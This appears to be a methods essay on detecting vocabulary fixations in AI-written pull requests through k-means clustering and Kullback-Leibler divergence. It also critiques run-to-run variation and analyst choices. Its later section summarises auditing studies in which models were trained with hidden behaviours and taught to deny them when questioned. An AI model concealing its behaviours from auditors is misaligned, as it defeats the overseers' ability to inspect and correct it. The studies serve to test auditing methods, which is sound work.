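divergence = the sum, over all words in the text, of p × ln(p / q)

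The result is zero if the text uses words in the same proportions as the profile, and it grows as the two sets of proportions move further apart. Ordinary k-means uses squared distances instead. Liu's *Clustering with Bregman Divergences* describes a generalisation of k-means to a family of such measures that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The following invented example has a vocabulary of three words and two groups. "Seam" is an established programming term for a place where one can change what a program does without editing the code there.

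| Word | Text | Profile of group 1 | Profile of group 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| fix | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| add | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| seam | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

For group 1, the divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.35) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), or 0.33. For group 2 it is 0.03, so the text goes in group 2. "Fix" is the text's most common word and is twice as common in group 1 as in group 2, but "seam" determines the result because it is eight times as common in group 2. Each "seam" counts as much toward group 2 as three occurrences of "fix" count toward group 1. Words with very uneven rates dominate the sorting, which is one more reason to drop a word that only 17 accounts use.

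The study's main strength is that the program receives no list of suspicious words and no dates. The growing group emerged from the vocabulary alone, whereas a check for "goblin" starts with someone suspecting that word. Abraham could look up afterwards when the group's texts had appeared.

But the method doesn't separate style from language or subject, since all three affect which words a text contains. One of the eight groups consists of French and Spanish texts, and others contain descriptions of design work or of the user-facing parts of a website. Some of the growth could therefore come from a change in what programmers work on, for example if agents made it more common to add long test suites. Comparing descriptions of similar changes, such as fixes for the same kind of bug, would remove much of this effect.

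K-means also assigns every text to a group, even if the text fits none of them well. The project's page says that the group "appeared in 2026", but it already had 1.0% of the texts at the start of 2025. Those early texts may just have been closer to this profile than to the other seven. The 1.0% is still useful as a rough false alarm rate. If people wrote in 2026 as they did at the start of 2025, about 1% of their texts would land in the group by accident, so nearly all of the 45% needs another explanation.

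### Eight groups and 32 runs

Abraham chose the number of groups, eight, and the minimum word frequency after seeing results. Neither choice is unreasonable, but either could have changed the 45% figure. With four groups, the growing group might have absorbed other technical texts and become larger. With 16, it might have split into one group about tests and another about databases, neither above 30%. A lower minimum frequency would include more rare words, which affect the sorting most because their rates are the most uneven.

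Abraham first tried using the release dates of AI models to shape the groups, but found the result unconvincing and dropped the idea. That was probably fortunate, because a method given the release dates may find a change at those dates whether or not one occurred.

Even with every setting fixed, the group's final share ranged from 36.3% to 63.8% across 32 runs. K-means improves its starting profiles in small steps, so different starting profiles can lead to different final groups. Texts that lie between two profiles may belong to the growing group in one run and to its neighbour in another.

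Collecting more pull requests would hardly narrow this range. If a month's 2,400 texts were independent, the sampling error on a 45% share would be only about two percentage points either way. Bursts within a window might double that. The runs differ by 27.5 points, so a margin of error based on the sample size would be far too small.

Readers can rely on the direction of the change, because even the lowest final share is far above the published starting share of 1.0%. The final share varies too much between runs to be reported as "almost half". "Between 36% and 64%, depending on the run" would be a fair summary, although it still leaves out the effect of choosing eight groups.

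An analyst can handle the variation by keeping the run with the smallest total divergence. This rule avoids an arbitrary choice, but the best run may be only slightly better than one with a very different share. Recording how many of the 32 runs put each text in the growing group is more informative. Texts that land there in 30 or more runs form a core that doesn't depend on the starting point. The analyst could then report, for example, that the core made up 30% of recent texts and another 30% moved in and out, instead of giving a single percentage.

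### Why the choices should come first

An analyst who tries every combination of five group counts, four frequency cut-offs and 32 starting points has 640 results to choose from, so the published one can be extreme even if nobody cheats. People naturally stop adjusting when the output looks sensible, and an analyst who already suspects that agents overuse certain words will find a group full of those words more sensible than one without them.

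The same problem affects any search for fixations. The analyst decides which spellings count, whether to treat each reply or each conversation as one text, which model supplies the baseline, how many texts a word must appear in and whether to remove quotations. Suppose a model has no fixation on lanterns and each of 20 independent analyses has a 5% chance of finding one. The chance that at least one does is 64%. Twenty analyses of the same logs overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. Correcting for the number of words tested doesn't account for the number of analyses tried.

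Fixing the choices in advance solves the problem if the analyst knows enough to make them, but often nobody does. Abraham could hardly have known that eight groups would suit pull requests before trying some other number. The analyst can instead choose the settings on one part of the data and apply them once to the rest, as with candidate words. For this study, the natural test would use later texts. Abraham's project collects new pull requests every day, so anyone could freeze the eight profiles, assign each new text to the nearest one and see whether the growing group keeps its share. The profiles must stay frozen because recalculating the groups with each day's texts could change both the definition of the growing group and its earlier shares.

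The alternative is to run every reasonable combination of choices and publish the whole range of results. A fixation that appears in 600 of 640 versions is convincing even if the analyst looked at all of them first. If it appears in only 40, the analyst needs a good explanation of why those 40 are the right ones. This approach takes more computing but less planning, and it suits old logs for which no new sample exists.

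### What the study can't show

Gruber presents the project as evidence of how repetitive Claude is in its pull requests. The data don't support a claim that strong, because the analysis doesn't identify any text as written by a model, let alone by Claude. Abraham accepts this and points out that tracking Claude would require labelled texts.

Some descriptions do have labels, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a line saying that it generated the text. An analyst could collect descriptions with this line, delete the line, and assign the remaining text to the eight frozen profiles. If 90% of these texts landed in the growing group and only 20% of texts with another agent's label did, it would be reasonable to call the group Claude's style. The test would be imperfect because people who leave such a line in place may also edit the text less than others do.

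The texts are also short, with a median of 65 words. Suppose a style's telltale words together make up one word in every 100. About 52% of its 65-word texts would contain none of them. The program would have to sort those texts by ordinary words such as "add" and "test", whose rates in such a short text are mostly due to chance. This may explain part of the variation between runs. Repeating the analysis with only the texts above 200 words would show whether it does, but would exclude people who write briefly.

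Growth in the group doesn't show that any model's habit became stronger. As with the excess words in medical abstracts, the share depends on both how many people use a model and how distinctively it writes, and some writers may have picked up the vocabulary from agents. The monthly counts for "spine" rose by about 50% a month from January to April 2026, then doubled in each of the next two months, which fits gradual adoption at least as well as a sudden change in one model. Wayne tried to match the rise to the release of a particular model but found no convincing candidate.

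The records also don't include the instructions that a programmer gave an agent. If a programmer asks for "a clean seam between these two modules", the description will probably contain the word "seam", and a chat log would show that the programmer used it first. Pull requests can therefore show that a vocabulary is spreading, but not that a model used it more than its prompts called for.

### Planting a pattern to find

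A method that looks convincing can still miss most fixations or report some that don't exist, and the best way to find out is to test it on data with a known answer. Abraham did this by planting a writing pattern to see whether the clustering would recover it. Such a test can show that the method can separate a style from the surrounding texts, but not who wrote the group that grew to 45%.

Other researchers plant the habit in a model instead of in the texts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, loyalty to a certain country or opposition to AI regulation. Half were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half were trained on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the assistant had shown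 it. Two kinds of further training taught the models not to admit to the behaviour.

Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator and questioned each version 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and a judge model counted a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
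|---|---:|
| None | 35.5% |
| One of three other ways to prompt the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

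Each of the three best tools combines one of the prompting methods in the second row with a helper model, which wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers together. Without the helper model, the methods added nothing. Varied prompts apparently mattered more than any trick for getting around the model's training, which supports the advice to test for a favourite philosopher with thousands of different questions.

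The averages hide large differences between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries of conversations from an automatic auditing program, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 and the deference in 41. The overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, because the program helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. Testing a method on only one planted behaviour could therefore make it look much better or worse than it is overall.

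The investigator's success also depended on how the model acquired the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded against 83–87% of the versions trained on documents. The tool's advantage was modest on versions trained on conversations, and largely disappeared when those versions had the stronger training against confession. A habit like ChatGPT's goblins, which spread partly through example replies, is probably closer to the harder case of training on conversations. But nobody trained ChatGPT to hide its goblins, and the investigator reliably found behaviours that appeared in everyday replies, such as flattery.

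The scoring was generous, since an investigator that submits ten guesses can succeed even if nine are wrong. It would presumably also submit ten for a model with nothing to find. The success rates don't show how many false alarms an analyst would have to check.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used a design closer to log analysis. The researchers sent 1,000 real user prompts to an original model and to a copy with a planted habit, then looked for systematic differences between the replies. In one method, a language model described how each pair of replies differed, a program grouped similar descriptions, and the language model summarised each group. The other method compared features from a separate model's internal activity as it read the replies. The researchers checked every proposed difference on 500 new prompts.

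Both methods found the first planted habit, risky financial advice. The proposed difference applied to 17 of the 500 new pairs (3.4%) and identified the right model every time. The habit would look constant if judged only by accuracy, and negligible if judged only by frequency. The altered model's replies were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496. Only the first method reported this, although simply measuring length would have revealed it immediately.

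Neither method found the second habit, an unspoken assumption that the user was a woman. Both instead detected shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken replies, which were real differences but side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the prompts were likely to bring out the assumption and that the replies never stated it, so no analysis of those replies could have found it. A planted habit therefore tests the choice of prompts as much as the statistics, and a search may find nothing only because its prompts didn't elicit the habit.

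Some models also fail to learn the habit. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that trained behaviours appeared at very different rates, and that some models, especially smaller ones trained on rare behaviours, never showed theirs during evaluation. If 20 of 100 models never show the habit and a tool finds it in 60, the detection rate is 60% if those 20 are included and 75% if they are excluded. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by confirming that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the untrained original.

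These studies mostly planted attitudes, and their detection rates say little about how well keyness would find an overused word. A similar test for words costs much less, because it needs no training. The analyst can insert an invented name into a known share of a model's replies and run the full search. Suppose the target and the baseline each have 10,000 replies, the name never occurs in the baseline, and the search covers 50,000 words. With the corrected G2 cut-off of 23.9, applied to replies instead of mentions, the name has to appear in at least 18 replies. If each reply has the same independent chance of containing it, these are the chances of detection:

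| Share of replies with the name | Expected number of replies | Chance of detection |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 70% |
| 0.3% | 30 | 99% |

A search of this size would nearly always miss a name that the model uses in one reply out of 1,000, even if the comparison model never uses it. To measure the false alarm rate, the analyst can randomly split the baseline replies into two halves and run the same search on them. The same model wrote both halves, so any word the search finds is a false alarm.
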